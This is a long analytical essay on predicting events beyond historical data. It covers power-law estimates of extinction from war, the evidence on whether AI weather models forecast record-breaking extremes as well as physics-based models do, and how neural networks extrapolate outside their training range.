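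Under a power law with an index of 0.53, about 30% of the wars that reach any given size go on to reach ten times that size. The same percentage applies to growth from 100,000 deaths to a million and from 800 million to 8 billion. The record contains a dozen or so wars that test this prediction over the first range, but none that test it over the second.

### From one war to a century

The researcher Stephen Clare used Braumoeller's figure to estimate the risk over the 77 years to 2100. He doubled it to 6 in 10,000, because wars also kill civilians and everyone could be dead well before battle deaths reached 8 billion. If wars keep starting once every two years, the chance that at least one of them kills everyone is

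$$1-(1-0.0006)^{38.5}\approx2.3\%$$

Clare also considered the possibility that nuclear deterrence, trade and other changes have made war less likely. He assumed that, in that case, wars start 80% less often and each is half as likely to reach extinction level, which lowers the risk to 0.23%.

To weigh the two hypotheses, he started with 65% on constant risk and 35% on a durable peace. By his count there had been no major war between great powers for 77 years. At the historical rate of two per century, the chance of that was 21%. At a fifth of that rate it was about 73%. Updating on this evidence happens to reverse the weights, so his final estimate was

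$$0.35\times2.3\%+0.65\times0.23\%\approx0.95\%$$

or about 0.0124% a year. Clare called it a strong assumption that the power law holds so far beyond the data. He found it hard to imagine the Second World War escalating until it had killed every Australian farmer.

### The same record with 111 distributions

Vasco Grilo objected that power laws often overstate extreme risks, because the tails of real distributions eventually fall faster. He took annual combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014, assumed that as many civilians died, and expressed the total as a share of world population. He fitted 111 types of distribution to the deadliest tenth of the years. The median annual probability of extinction among the 100 best fits was $6.4\times10^{-14}$.

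Grilo had changed the unit from deaths per war to the share of humanity killed per year. He reasoned that a war killing 8 billion people over a century wouldn't end the species if births continued, and that world population grew during both world wars. Clauset argues against dividing by world population because doing so assumes that everyone contributes equally to violence, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen bloodier. Population has also grown so much that dividing by it makes almost any steady series of wars look like a decline.

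But the unit explains very little of the gap. When Grilo fitted a power law to his yearly shares, he got an annual extinction risk of 0.0122%, almost the same as Clare's. The match is partly a coincidence, because Clare's figure includes his allowances for civilians and for a durable peace.

The family of distributions matters much more. On the same data, Grilo's fitted generalised Pareto distribution, the standard form for tails in extreme value theory, had an upper limit and gave a probability of exactly zero. Both curves appeared to fit almost perfectly, with $R^2$ values of 99.7% and 99.8%. However, the deadliest tenth of 199 years is only 20 years, and Grilo compared each curve with a histogram of about four or five bars, which is easy to match. Clauset, who commented on a draft, told him that a high $R^2$ does not indicate a good fit for heavy-tailed data.

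A less extreme choice of family also changes the estimate. One log-normal distribution puts a quarter of wars above 26,625 deaths and agrees with Clauset's power law at the size of the Second World War. Among 95 wars, it predicts seven with more than 500,000 deaths, while the power law predicts five. That difference is too small to tell the two distributions apart reliably, but the log-normal makes a war with 8 billion deaths about a tenth as likely as the power law does.

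Grilo's 111 distributions gave annual risks from zero to 2.95%, so the combined estimate depended heavily on how he combined them. The mean of the best 100 was 0.132%, about 20 billion times the median. He preferred the median because a few high estimates can dominate the mean. In one of his examples, the average of 33 models was about $10^{-13}$, and adding one model that gave 0.0219% raised it to $6\times10^{-6}$.

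Probability theory, though, requires combining rival hypotheses about a single tail with a weighted mean, as in model averaging. A median can be almost zero even if 49% of the weight is on models that predict a serious risk. Grilo is right that a simple mean is also a poor choice, since the number of curves in a software library isn't evidence about war. Some of the curves are also clearly wrong. In a later study, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), he notes that an annual risk of 5% would have given humanity almost no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000.

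Surviving those six centuries doesn't rule out the power law, because a risk of 0.0122% a year gives a 93% chance of surviving them. If the power law gets even 1% of the weight, the average across models is at least about 1 in 800,000 a year. To defend an estimate in the trillionths, one would have to be almost certain that every heavy-tailed model is wrong.

### Fitting only the deadliest years

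Grilo's later study makes a better case for a low estimate. It uses the Conflict Catalog, which covers 1400 to 2000 and includes civilian deaths. He fitted power laws to successively smaller sets of the deadliest years. The tail indices in the table are implied by the other columns.

| Years used | Smallest share of humanity killed | Implied tail index | Annual chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
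| Deadliest 287 | 0.034% | 1.0 | about 1 in 8,000 |
| Deadliest 132 | 0.1% | 1.4 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Deadliest 32 | about 0.6% | 4.4 | 1 in 110 billion |

Using nearly half the data, Grilo again got roughly Clare's figure. The tail bends downwards where deaths reach about 0.1% of world population, so the estimate falls quickly once he leaves out the less deadly years. He trusts the last row most, because the death tolls in those years are closest to extinction and he thinks 32 data points are enough.

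Clauset had warned him that the far end of a sample is noisy, and that data from a true power law often seem to bend there. Noise probably can't explain the last row if the 32 years are independent, since an index of 1 would almost never produce an estimate of 4.4. But the years don't look independent. According to *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, the deadliest years were in the first half of the seventeenth century because of the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648), so most of the 32 points may come from that one war. They would show how deaths varied from year to year within it, which helps little in estimating how large a different war could become.

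Those years also depend on a correction for missing records. Peter Brecke, who compiled the catalogue, estimated that it contains 3% to 5% of actual deaths in 1400, rising to about 90% in 1900, but he described this as little better than a wild guess. Grilo's version of the correction multiplies the deaths recorded in the 1630s by about 12, which assumes that unrecorded wars elsewhere rose and fell with the one in Germany. Without the correction, the deadliest years are those of the two world wars.

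Grilo says we should expect a bend because deaths can't exceed the population. That limit must matter eventually, but it doesn't explain a bend at 0.1% of the population, where a year's deaths would still have to increase a thousandfold to reach the limit.

### A tail bounded by world population

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, built an upper limit on deaths into their model. They collected 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 deaths including civilians, and scaled the deaths to a world population of 7.2 billion. On this scale, the 73 million deaths of the Second World War become 228 million. Above a threshold of 145,000 scaled deaths, they estimated a shape parameter γ of about 1.59, or a tail index of 0.63. A tail index below 1 implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for deaths in a finite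 population.

To solve this, they stretch the scale so that the limit moves to infinity. Let *Y* be the deaths in a conflict, *L* the threshold and *H* the world population. They define a new variable, which they call the dual:

$$Z=L-H\log\frac{H-Y}{H-L}$$

When *Y* is small compared with *H*, *Z* is almost equal to *Y*. The Second World War moves only from 228 million to 232 million. A war that killed 90% of humanity would move from 6.5 billion to 16.6 billion, and one that killed everyone would move to infinity. *Z* has no upper limit, so Cirillo and Taleb can fit a generalised Pareto distribution with a power-law tail to it. They then reverse the transformation to get the distribution of *Y*. With α = 1/γ, scale σ and *c* = ασ/*H*, its mean is

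$$E[Y]=L+(H-L)\,e^{c}\,c^{\alpha}\int_c^\infty t^{-\alpha}e^{-t}\,dt$$

They call this the "shadow mean" because it includes possible wars that the sample doesn't. They report a shadow mean of 36.9 million deaths for conflicts above the threshold, which is 2.08 times the sample average of 17.7 million. Putting their published estimates of γ and σ into the formula gives about 31 million, or 1.7 times the sample average. When they randomly removed up to a tenth of the conflicts above the threshold, γ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of trials, so the heavy tail didn't depend on a few doubtful records.

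The shadow mean corrects a real bias, since a sample from such a heavy tail usually lacks the rarest and largest events. But under the fitted model, about 60% of the shadow mean comes from conflicts deadlier, relative to population, than any of the 565 in the data. The deadliest of the 565, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, killed about 19% of the people then alive. The estimate therefore depends on the shape of the tail between 19% and 100% of the population.

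Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, defend the transformation because it is smoother than cutting the distribution off, which lets them use extreme value theory. When researchers applied the method to epidemics, Corral (2020), in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*, objected that it imposes an arbitrary form on the tail. Infinitely many other transformations would respect the same limit and give different means. *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024) adds that the mean is finite simply because the transformation forces it to be.

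These calculations partly support Corral. Cutting off the fitted power law at 7.2 billion deaths lowers the mean from about 31 million to about 21 million. Where the limit is set matters more. If no war could kill more than a quarter of humanity, the formula would give about 18 million, almost the same as the sample average.

The transformation also does little to reduce the risk of near-extinction. It implies that about 1 in 930 conflicts above the threshold would kill 90% of humanity, compared with 1 in 520 under the unadjusted power law. So the size of the world population can't by itself justify Grilo's very low estimates, which require something that stops wars well before they kill everyone.

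### Whether future wars belong to the old regime

Clare argues that globalisation, machine guns and bombs had made larger wars possible by the time of the Second World War, so it wasn't just an unlucky draw from the same distribution as earlier wars. He thinks the distribution has shifted again since, citing more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, advances in biotechnology and military interest in autonomous weapons. Cirillo and Taleb similarly note that a war involving the Romans could hardly have affected the Americas.

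Another critic compared Grilo's method to predicting asteroid impacts from the deaths they caused in the past 200 years. Such a prediction would make an impact that kills a billion people look practically impossible, although other evidence about collisions shows that it isn't. Grilo replied that asteroid deaths in that period fell short of extinction by a factor of at least 10 million, while the deadliest year of war fell short by a factor of only a few hundred. This is a fair reason to trust the war record more, but a factor of a few hundred is still a long way to extrapolate if the mechanism that produces war deaths has changed.

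Grilo's main reply was that when people don't understand an event well, they tend to give it a probability between 1% and 99%, because most events in everyday life fall in that range. The true probability could be one in a million or one in a billion. He added that the share of humanity killed each year fell slightly between 1400 and 2000, even though weapons improved enormously, but he concedes that the direction of this trend may depend on his correction for missing records.

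Grilo is right that an intuitive guess of 10% for extinction after a very large war could be far too high. That makes such guesses unreliable, but it doesn't support any particular lower number. The historical trend is also weak evidence about weapons that armies have hardly used. Clare accepted that his estimate was too high, perhaps by a factor of ten, but he thought Grilo had overcorrected. If the starting estimate is 1 in 16 trillion, almost nothing we could learn about current weapons would raise it to a level worth worrying about.

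A new regime could also be safer. Deterrence may stop wars between nuclear powers from growing, and the political scientists Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky argued in 2004 that very large wars become too complex to manage and too unpopular to continue. We can't yet tell from the record whether anything has changed. Clauset counts one war with at least 26,625 battle deaths every 6.2 years before 1940 and one every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003, but a model with constant risk gives a 62% chance of a period at least that peaceful. He estimates that the pattern would have to last about another hundred years to be convincing. Since the data can't yet confirm that the rate of these wars has halved, we can't learn much from them about wars 300,000 times larger.

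### Escalation and other evidence

Data on how wars grow are more promising. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) divides a war's battle deaths in each year by those of the year before, using data from 1946 to 2008. In any further year of fighting, a war had about a 10% chance of roughly doubling in intensity and a 1% chance of growing tenfold or more. Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year tended to shrink the next year, but large interstate wars did not.

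Clauset and colleagues then simulated interstate wars. Without escalation, the simulations produced too few large wars. When wars of any size were equally likely to escalate or de-escalate, the simulated sizes came close to the real ones. This gives the power law a mechanism, which Grilo's fitted curves lack. However, the evidence on interstate wars is just 97 year-to-year changes from 18 wars. The researchers also assumed that large interstate wars don't limit themselves, partly because states can tax and conscript. They suggest that a country's population may limit the size of its civil wars, and world population must eventually limit interstate wars too.

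Escalation may not follow fixed rules even within one war. *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) fits power laws to deaths per event and finds that the tail temporarily became heavier in periods with more severe events, although the statistical support is weak.

Weekly or battle-level records of interstate wars could show whether the largest ones slow down as civil wars do. If so, the power law should bend and Clare's estimate should fall. If the largest wars keep escalating even after states have mobilised most of their resources, Grilo's steepest curves become hard to defend. Grilo could also test those curves with his existing data by counting each war once and checking whether the steep tail remains.

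Evidence about survival could change both sides' views further. Grilo calculated that, under any of his fitted distributions, an annual extinction risk as high as 0.0122% would require at least a 14.8% chance that a war killing a tenth of humanity in a year kills everyone. He considers that chance far too high, while Clare called it high but "perhaps not ludicrously high". Researchers can gather this evidence by studying how much food people could grow after a nuclear exchange and whether an engineered pathogen could reach isolated populations.

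## Forecasting weather beyond historical records

Weather is a good test of whether a model fitted to past data can predict conditions absent from those data. Nobody can check an estimate of a war that kills everyone, but weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right, and local records are broken often enough to provide a usable number of cases. People who think extrapolation needs a stable mechanism would expect predictions of record-breaking weather to require physical equations.

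### Two kinds of forecasting model

A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and uses the equations of motion to calculate how it will change. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading model of this kind. Its most detailed forecast, HRES, uses the same equations even when a temperature passes the local record.

An AI weather model is a neural network that learns from past weather to predict the atmosphere's state a few hours ahead. To forecast further ahead, it uses each prediction as the input for the next. Most of these models train on data from 1979 onwards in ERA5, a reconstruction of global weather.

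AI models still depend on physics indirectly. ERA5 combines observations with a physics-based model, and AI forecasts usually start from a state that such a model helped to estimate. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) concludes that AI shifts the need for physical models instead of removing it. The dispute is whether the network can predict conditions unlike its training examples without solving the physical equations itself.

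### Records broken in 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 as the records. In 2020, ERA5 passed the heat records 162,751 times, the cold records 32,991 times and the wind records 53,345 times. (These are not independent events, since one heatwave can break records in many cells.)

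Across all weather in 2020, the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi generally had smaller errors than HRES, except that Pangu-Weather did worse on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES did better than all three at almost every lead time, which is how far ahead the forecast is made.

The AI models' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were capped near the highest local value in the training data. HRES's error on cold records hardly changed with the margin, and HRES underpredicted heat and wind records only mildly. The results for 2018 were similar. Zhang and colleagues concluded that current AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. They expected AI models that forecast probabilities to have the same problem, because those models learn from the same data.

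### Why a forecast of the average falls short

Several papers published in October 2026 dispute this conclusion. One of their arguments is that models like GraphCast learn by minimising squared error, and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes.

Suppose a town's July record is 38°C and, given everything a forecaster could know, tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 36°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. A perfect forecast of the average is 36°C, and its errors cancel out over many such days. But on the 16% of days that break the record, the temperature averages 39.05°C, so the forecast is about 3 degrees too low. It is 4.75 degrees too low on days that break the record by at least 2 degrees, and 6.6 degrees too low on days that break it by at least 4 degrees. These errors come from evaluating only the hot days,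 without the cooler ones that balanced them, and not from any cap on the forecast.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove this in general. If μ is the true average of the outcome *Z* given the available information, and *u* is a threshold that *Z* may or may not exceed, then

$$E[\mu-Z\mid Z>u]=\mu-E[Z\mid Z>u]<0$$

Raising *u* can only make this more negative or leave it unchanged.

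HRES had to forecast the same selected days, so this doesn't yet explain why it did better. The difference is that HRES is a single simulated future, which doesn't shrink towards the average. Measure temperatures in standard deviations from the local norm, and let *X* be a forecast that varies as much as the actual temperature *Z* and has a correlation of ρ with it. If the two are jointly normal, the best forecast of the average based on *X* is ρ*X*. On days when the actual temperature is *z*, *X* averages ρ*z* and ρ*X* averages ρ²*z*, so they fall short by

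$$(1-\rho)\,z\quad\text{and}\quad(1-\rho^2)\,z$$

With ρ = 0.9 and a temperature 4 standard deviations above the norm, *X* falls short by 0.4 on average and ρ*X* by 0.76. Over all days, however, ρ*X* has the slightly smaller root mean square error, 0.436 against 0.447. Two forecasts with identical information can therefore reproduce the main pattern in Zhang and colleagues' results, in which the forecast of the average is more accurate overall but less accurate on extremes, and the gap widens as the extremes grow.

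This probably isn't the whole explanation. The gap between the two shortfalls is ρ(1 − ρ)*z*, which is close to zero when a forecast is nearly certain. But Zhang and colleagues found that HRES's advantage on records was largest at short lead times, when forecasts are most certain.

Scoring only the extremes rewards any model that predicts extremes too often, a selection problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. To address this, the researchers also compared how many records each model caught with how many of its predicted records happened, which accounts for false alarms. In another check, they used only cases where both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES did better in both checks.

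A later paper by Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, examines the choice of score more closely. It compares HRES with three AI models on records set in 2022, using the same data to score all four. The table shows how many records each model missed and what share of its predicted records were false alarms.

| Model | Heat records missed | Heat false alarms | Wind records missed | Wind false alarms |
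|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |

HRES generally scored better when only observed records counted, and the AI models generally scored better at longer lead times when false alarms counted too. The first score ignores false alarms and the second can penalise them three times as heavily as equally large misses, so neither is neutral. Biegert and colleagues then assessed how much information each forecast contained separately from how well it was calibrated. All the models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather had the least.

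Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion more favourable to AI in an earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. They converted each model's forecasts into probabilities with the same statistical method before scoring them, and found that GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than HRES in most settings, including at record thresholds. However, the conversion used the same outcomes the forecasts were scored on, so the scores measure what a forecaster could potentially extract from each model, which may be more than anyone could achieve in advance.

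A planner who worries more about missing a heatwave than about a false alarm might reasonably prefer to use HRES forecasts without adjustment. But if the models contain similar information, the planner could instead use an AI model and issue warnings at a lower forecast temperature.

### Two estimates of the same weather

Nobody has a perfect measurement for every grid cell, so researchers score forecasts against an estimate of what happened, called the reference. One reference is ERA5, and another is HRES-fc0, the state of the atmosphere at the start of each HRES forecast. The two often disagree about extremes. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0. Only 317,268 records appeared in both.

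Van Velthoven and colleagues tested how much this matters by re-evaluating the 2020 forecasts on a coarser grid. They chose the records in ERA5 and measured the errors of two-day forecasts against each reference. The table gives root mean square errors, in degrees for temperature and metres per second for wind.

| Records | Reference for errors | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
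| Heat | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat | HRES-fc0 | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Cold | ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| Cold | HRES-fc0 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.69 |
| Wind | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind | HRES-fc0 | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

For the same forecasts and events, every AI model beats HRES on temperature when ERA5 is the reference, but HRES beats all of them when HRES-fc0 is the reference. On wind, HRES has the smaller error with either reference.

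In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. This standard practice is meant to avoid penalising a model for differences between the two references, but it may have favoured HRES here because the records were identified using ERA5. Some cells count as records partly because ERA5 is too warm there, and this excess warmth increases the error of forecasts scored against ERA5 but not those scored against HRES-fc0. When Van Velthoven and colleagues also used HRES-fc0 to identify the heat records, HRES's error rose from 0.87 to 1.16 degrees.

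Zhang and colleagues also checked for this problem. They scored HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against HRES-fc0, using records selected from the same data, and HRES still performed best. This is fairly strong evidence that mixed references don't explain the whole result, especially since GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned its operational version on data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year. However, HRES-fc0 comes from the same forecasting system as HRES, so using it to score every model may still give HRES a slight advantage.

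### Forecasting a whole distribution

Most weather services also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts of different possible futures. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble has 50 members with slightly different starting states, and recent AI models can generate ensembles too. An ensemble can assign a substantial probability to a record even when its average stays below the record, so users don't have to judge the ensemble by its average.

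To score such forecasts, Van Velthoven and colleagues used

$$\int_u^\infty\bigl[F(z)-\mathbf 1\{x\le z\}\bigr]^2\,dz$$

Here *u* is the record, *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than *z*, and the indicator is 1 if the actual value *x* is at most *z* and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. If *x* stays below the record, any probability the forecast assigned to values above *u* still raises the score, so the score penalizes false alarms as well as misses.

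One study compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's ensemble over land in 2022, with records from 1979 to 2021. At a lead time of two days, the AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better for heat records and 34% to 41% better for cold records. At ten days, their advantage shrank to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold.

They then raised the threshold beyond the record, in steps scaled to how much each month's extreme usually varies from year to year. At two standard deviations beyond the heat record, the AI models' advantage in two-day forecasts grew to between 55% and 62%. This is weak evidence against a cap, because only 28 combinations of grid cell and time passed that threshold. ECMWF's ensemble also forecast such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so most of the AI models' advantage came from fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases, the forecasts from Google DeepMind's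 WeatherNext 2 were 18% worse than ECMWF's by a score covering the whole distribution.

The evidence for cold is better. All four AI ensembles did better than ECMWF at two days on the 203 cases that were two standard deviations beyond the record. WeatherNext 2's average score was 0.38, about half of ECMWF's 0.74 (lower is better).

In two-day forecasts of record-level wind, three of the AI ensembles were 16% to 19% better than ECMWF's ensemble, while a smaller model, GenCast-mini, was 29% worse. The advantage tended to shrink at longer lead times for conditions further beyond the record. In ten-day forecasts of conditions two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and another model, U-Cast, were about 5% worse than ECMWF's ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better.

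Wessel and colleagues studied heat alone, on a finer grid and up to five days ahead. Using HRES-fc0 as the reference, they compared WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast, another Google DeepMind model, with ECMWF's ensemble. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between an event's forecast probability and its outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if it doesn't). For heat records three days ahead, the AI models' scores were 24% and 21% better than ECMWF's.

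Between 39% and 45% of the observed records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was above every member of ECMWF's ensemble even 12 hours ahead, while the AI models still gave substantial probability to values near it. A simple statistical correction reduced ECMWF's share of missed records to between 9% and 16%, which suggests that much of the problem was too narrow a spread. After the correction, ECMWF's Brier score for records was still worse than the AI models' scores.

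In the study, the AI ensemble averages had errors of 1.4 to 2.9 degrees on observed records, and ECMWF's ensemble average had errors of 2.8 to 4.1 degrees. HRES forecast higher temperatures than the ECMWF average on more than 80% of the records. These results support the argument that a physics-based forecast of the average also underpredicts records.

The AI models' advantage again depended on the reference data. Most of it disappeared when Wessel and colleagues scored the models against ERA5, so the team also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than ECMWF's ensemble at forecasting record-breaking station measurements three days ahead, and 19% better 12 hours later, when it was daytime over most of the land. Both AI models still missed about half of these records entirely, while ECMWF's ensemble missed 62% to 63%.

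These replies refute a general claim that AI models must do worse than physics-based ones on local records. They don't show that the AI models can extrapolate, and Wessel and colleagues acknowledge this. WeatherNext 2 had trained on data through 2021, while the data they used to define records ended in 2017, so some of the "record" temperatures may have had local precedents in its training data. More importantly, London had never reached 40°C before July 2022, but that temperature was already ordinary in many other places, and the models train on data from around the world.

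### Removing the strongest storms

Researchers can control which events are new to a model by removing them from its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained an AI model called FourCastNet without any sample in which air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this roughly removed tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5. They then tested the model on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

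A model trained without strong tropical cyclones forecast ordinary weather and the storms' tracks about as well as the model trained on all the data. But its storms stopped intensifying soon after they reached 988 hectopascals and barely got below 980. When the forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. Another version, trained with the same number of samples removed at random but with the strong storms kept, performed about as well as the full model, so the smaller data set didn't cause these errors.

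Selection on extreme outcomes can't explain this result, because all versions were tested on the same storms and differed only in their training data. The training data also contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. Those storms get their energy differently and have a different relation between wind and pressure, and the model couldn't apply what it had learned from them to tropical cyclones.

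Removing strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from FourCastNet's training data had a much smaller effect. Versions trained without them in the North Atlantic or the western Pacific still predicted that storms there would intensify, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. In the western Pacific, the restricted version did about as well as the full model on 3 of the 13 storms. FourCastNet had apparently transferred what it learned about strong cyclones from one ocean to another.

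### Rain in Dubai

The same group calls this transfer "translocation", meaning that a model learns from equally strong or stronger events of the same kind elsewhere. The group distinguishes it from extrapolation, where the model learns from weaker events in the same place. A model can successfully forecast a local record either way.

In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth. In ERA5, 12-hour rainfall averaged over a box 100 km across peaked at 60 mm, while the highest value there in the training data was 33 mm.

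In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that GraphCast predicted 55 mm of rain five days before a storm and about 41 mm eight days before. FuXi predicted the storm's timing and location but stayed below 33 mm at five days. The training data included many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more, so GraphCast's forecast is not clear evidence of extrapolation. GraphCast did poorly on some of the hemisphere's heaviest rainfall from such storms, for which the training data had fewer stronger examples.

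Translocation is a plausible explanation, but the researchers didn't prove it. Retraining GraphCast without the similar storms would have cost too much, so they calculated which parts of the world affected its forecast for Dubai and found some influence from very distant regions. This shows that the network can use distant information, but not which training storms it learned from. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm fairly accurately, so the case doesn't show an advantage for either kind of model.

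### Newer cyclone forecasts

FourCastNet is an older model that issues single forecasts, so its failure may not apply to current ensembles. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues evaluated AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). For 41 storms from 2025, they compared the probability each ensemble gave to the storm's actual position. WeatherNext 2 beat ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% of these storms, and GenCast beat it on 78%.

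Both AI models still predicted peak winds that were too weak, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The weak winds may come from the training data rather than a failure to extrapolate. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, and both models had trained on it before their developers fine-tuned them on HRES-fc0.

The models kept a realistic relation between wind and pressure. Across their forecasts, the rank correlation between the strongest wind and the lowest pressure was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in HRES-fc0. This suggests the networks may have learned some of the physics. But their training data included strong cyclones, so the result doesn't show that the relation would hold for storms stronger than any in that data.

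Some evidence suggests that a model can go beyond its training data when it doesn't have to forecast a particular storm. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a model that generates realistic rainstorms. Its developers withheld the most extreme storms from training, and the model still produced many storms beyond the boundary of the training data. Generating storms is easier than forecasting them, because a generated storm only has to be plausible, while forecasting requires identifying which of today's weak storms will become extreme.

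### A test that could settle the dispute

Researchers do not yet know why AI ensembles do well on local heat records. The models may have learned relations that still hold in hotter conditions, or they may be reusing examples from hotter places. Researchers disagree about whether the weaker results for wind come from the models, the training data or the scoring method.

The best test would combine the cyclone experiment with the newer methods of evaluation. Researchers would train one version of an AI ensemble without any heatwave above a certain severity anywhere in the world, a second without such heatwaves on one continent only, and a third with an equal number of ordinary days removed instead. All three would forecast severe heatwaves from later years. Researchers would compare them with ECMWF's ensemble, check all the forecasts against weather station observations, and include false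 alarms in the score. Using one of the smaller AI ensembles might keep the amount of computing manageable.

If the version trained without severe heatwaves assigned them about as much probability as ECMWF's ensemble did, without more false alarms, that would be strong evidence that a model can extrapolate without solving the equations. If it failed while the version missing one continent succeeded, translocation would be the better explanation. In that case, AI models could still forecast many local records but would be unreliable for heat with no precedent anywhere. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes from climate models to the training data. This might fix the weakness in practice, but the missing examples would then come from physical equations.

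## Neural networks and language models in unfamiliar conditions

The weather experiments don't show whether broad training can replace explicit assumptions about slopes, tails or mechanisms in unobserved conditions. A network trained on the whole world's weather may rarely encounter new conditions, and language models train on far more varied data. If broad training isn't enough, a network's predictions outside its data must depend on something else, such as how its designers built it.

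### Straight lines outside the data

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. A common kind, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, takes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. With one input *x* and one layer of these units, the network computes

$$f(x)=c+\sum_j a_j\max(0,\;w_jx+b_j)$$

Each unit adds a kink to the graph at $x=-b_j/w_j$. The graph is straight between kinks and stays straight indefinitely beyond the last one.

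Suppose such a network fits *x*² between −1 and 1, with a kink on the curve every 0.1. Its error in that range is at most 0.0025. But its last segment has a slope of 1.9, so it predicts 4.8 at *x* = 3, where the true value is 9, and 18.1 at *x* = 10, where the true value is 100. Adding more units between −1 and 1 improves the fit there but only moves the last slope closer to 2, so the prediction at 10 never gets above 19.

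A trained network could in principle have kinks beyond 1 and keep bending. But in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that an infinitely wide trained network with one layer of ReLUs approaches a straight line in every direction away from the origin, and that the error in its slope shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. In their experiments with ordinary networks, straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the data always had an *R*² above 0.99, and the predictions began to straighten almost at the edge of the data.

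These networks extrapolate well if the true relation is linear and the training data surround the origin. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant or restricted some inputs to one sign in the training data, the errors were much larger. Networks with other kinds of unit extrapolate differently. A two-layer network of squaring units extrapolated a quadratic well, but a four-layer one didn't, because it can also produce higher powers.

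The same paper reports networks that find shortest paths through graphs unlike those in training. If *w*(*u*, *v*) is the length of the link from *u* to *v*, the shortest distance to *v* is

$$d(v)=\min_u\,\bigl[d(u)+w(u,v)\bigr]$$

When the architecture takes the minimum, the trained part only has to learn addition, which is linear. This works because the designers already knew the non-linear step and built it in.

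### Networks that level off

The predictions of many modern networks flatten out far from their training data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies layer normalisation, a step that rescales the values in a layer to a fixed mean and variance. Doubling an already large input roughly doubles those values, and the rescaling cancels the change. The paper proves that if an infinitely wide, fully trained network includes this step anywhere, its output, averaged over random starting weights, stays bounded for every input. Without the step, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit.

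A bounded prediction can still be wrong. Ziomek and colleagues fitted small networks to a wave, a straight line and a quadratic. Ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with layer normalisation soon levelled off, which is wrong for both the line and the quadratic. The bound that Ziomek and colleagues prove also grows with the number of training examples, so it may be far above any outcome in the data.

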